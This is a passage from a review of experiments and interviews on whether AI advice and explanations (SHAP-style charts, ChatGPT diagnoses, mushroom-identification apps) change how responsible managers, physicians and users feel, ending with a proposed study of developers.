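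With a human expert, managers changed the forecast by 5.1% on average when they could not blame him and by 2.8% when they could. With the AI, they changed it by 5.2% when they could not blame it and by 6.0% when they could. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers prefer to share blame with a human. The evidence is thin, because the difference between the two patterns just missed statistical significance ($p=0.059$) and the two blamable groups had only 23 and 33 members. The managers also did not choose their adviser. And 82 of the original 225 had failed questions about the instructions, which may have left the groups less comparable than random assignment would have.

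Managers felt less responsible for the final forecast when they could blame the adviser, whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

A company rule made them feel less responsible. Many lenders could easily adopt a similar rule by asking loan officers for written reasons when they override the model but not when they follow it. This rewards officers for agreeing with the model, even though it seems like sensible record-keeping. A lender could remove the reward by asking for a sentence or two in both cases.

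Managers who felt more at ease interacting with AI changed the blamable AI's forecast less (4.5%, compared with 6.9% for the others), although this difference was also only marginally significant. Aschauer and colleagues think managers want a scapegoat who can defend the advice to their boss. If so, a chatbot that argues for its recommendation might be a better scapegoat than a bar chart. However, participants in the experiment only read a description of an AI and didn't talk to one.

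### Telling physicians who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling physicians who is responsible for a diagnosis affects its quality. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. All but the control group first read a statement dividing responsibility between physicians and the AI's developers. Each physician then diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and rationale, and could change their own diagnosis.

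Liu and Wu measured how often the final diagnosis was right and how far the physicians' confidence was from their accuracy. A smaller gap means better calibration.

| Arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| "Dynamic": reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.04 |

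Full responsibility made almost no difference. A hospital that adopted it would know whom to hold responsible, but might not get better diagnoses. The dynamic arrangement improved both accuracy and calibration. Equal sharing clearly worsened calibration. Accuracy was also lower, but that could be due to chance ($p=0.07$).

Liu and Wu define the gap as the difference between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Their figures make more sense as the difference between a physician's average confidence and their share of right answers. If the gap were calculated case by case, a value of 0.04 would mean that physicians had almost no confidence in any of their wrong answers, which is hard to believe. Using averages, and if the physicians were overconfident, those who shared responsibility equally were about 88% sure on average and right half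 the time.

Liu and Wu suggest that these physicians relaxed because somebody else was also responsible, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The physicians in both the equal and the dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so the two arrangements must have differed in which diagnoses people changed. The reminder may have worked just because it arrived when a second look was useful. Each group had only 24 physicians, so another hospital should repeat the experiment before redesigning its software around the result. Every group saw the AI's rationale, so the experiment cannot show what effect the rationale had.

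### What physicians want on the record

In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) showed ten American physicians, many still in training, a mock-up of a system that recommends prescriptions and had them talk through how they would use it. The physicians expected to be sued and did not describe AI as a relief. One said of prescribing in general that "it's still 100% on me". All ten worried that they or their colleagues would follow the AI without thinking, especially on a busy day.

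The mock-up had a box labelled as the AI's explanation, but the physicians drew their explanation from the whole screen, including the patient's record, other doctors' notes and links to clinical references. They already protect themselves by following guidelines and documenting that they consulted a specialist. An account of the model's calculation doesn't give them similar protection. They would benefit from a place to record why they agreed or disagreed with the recommendation, next to the evidence they had at the time.

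The physicians were not sure that a written record of their reasons for rejecting the AI's advice would protect them. One imagined a lawyer asking which guidelines she had relied on and how well she knew them. That worry is reasonable, since the recorded reason may be a bad one. But without a record, the lawyer can still show that the AI recommended something else, and the physician can answer only from memory. Most of the physicians said they would disregard an AI that disagreed with them, to avoid extra liability. That would be a poor defence if the AI was right, and they would lose its advice in the cases where it is most useful.

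The ten interviews show that people can feel fully responsible and still worry about relying too much on a model, but they are too few to establish how common these views are.

### Experiments that vary the explanation

A few experiments have randomly given some people an explanation and others none. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help. Some also saw which features had influenced each recommendation, much as in a SHAP chart. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent gave it more of the responsibility and trusted its competence more. People who did either also had more "negative consultations", in which they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But transparency also directly helped people resist wrong advice.

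This is the best evidence that explanations can make users feel relieved of responsibility, but it is only partly experimental. Matschak and colleagues randomised the explanation but only measured perceived transparency, responsibility and trust, so the links between those three are correlational. People who are inclined to leave decisions to software may also be inclined to call it transparent. The stakes were also low, since misjudging a price does little harm.

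When the harm was more serious, explanations did not reduce self-blame. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), people decided from photographs whether mushrooms were safe to pick, with advice from an AI app. Some were shown which parts of the picture had influenced the AI's advice, or similar pictures from its training data. Afterwards, everyone imagined giving a friend a mushroom that the app had wrongly labelled edible, and rated how much they and the AI were to blame for the poisoning.

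In the first experiment, with 410 people, self-blame on a seven-point scale averaged 5.34 without explanations and 5.53 with them. In the second, with 501 people, it averaged 4.61 without explanations and between 4.71 and 4.95 with three kinds of explanation. None of these four differences was statistically reliable, but self-blame was higher with explanations in every case. Allowing for chance, explanations could have lowered self-blame in the first experiment by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Explanations reduced blame of the AI from 4.15 to 3.72 in the first experiment, but did not reliably reduce it in the second.

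Someone who has seen that the app relied on the grass instead of the mushroom may feel they should have noticed the mistake. The second experiment gives this some support, since people who thought they could have recognised the error blamed themselves more. But the poisoning was imaginary, and self-blame after a disaster differs from feeling responsible while deciding. An explanation could make people less careful when they decide without reducing the guilt they feel afterwards.

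### The missing test on developers

All of these participants used an AI built by other people. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned data scientists or product managers to receive an explanation of their own model and measured how responsible they felt. The claim that explanation tools make the people who build AI feel less responsible is therefore inferred from studies of users and from interviews, in which practitioners shifted responsibility by pointing to other people more often than by citing a chart.

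A direct test could ask pairs, each made up of a data scientist and a product manager, to decide whether to release a loan model. All pairs would get the same accuracy figures. A third would get nothing else, a third would also get a correct SHAP chart, and a third would also get a chart that looked just as professional but contained no useful information. For half the pairs in each group, the researchers would plant an error in the data, such as impossible payment dates, that the correct chart would help reveal.

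Each person would rate their own responsibility, their partner's, the company's and the lender's on separate scales, so that raising one rating would not require lowering another. They would give these ratings privately, once at release and again after learning that the model had wrongly refused someone. The researchers would also record who opened the data, who asked for a delay and who wrote a warning. A small bonus for releasing on time would imitate the pressure that product managers describe.

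The main obstacle is recruitment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For $d=0.25$, the size of the drop in blame of the AI in the first mushroom experiment, that is about 250, or 750 of each profession for three groups. Kaur and colleagues' larger studies of practitioners had fewer than 200 participants each. Having each pair judge several models, some with charts and some without, would reduce the number considerably.

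If both charts lowered felt responsibility, people would be taking comfort from having an explanation, whatever it contained. If the correct chart raised felt responsibility, but only in pairs with a planted error, they would be responding to what they had learned. Researchers would still need to check the ratings against the delays and warnings, because an applicant is better off with a product manager who feels relieved but holds back a faulty model than with one who feels terrible but releases it.
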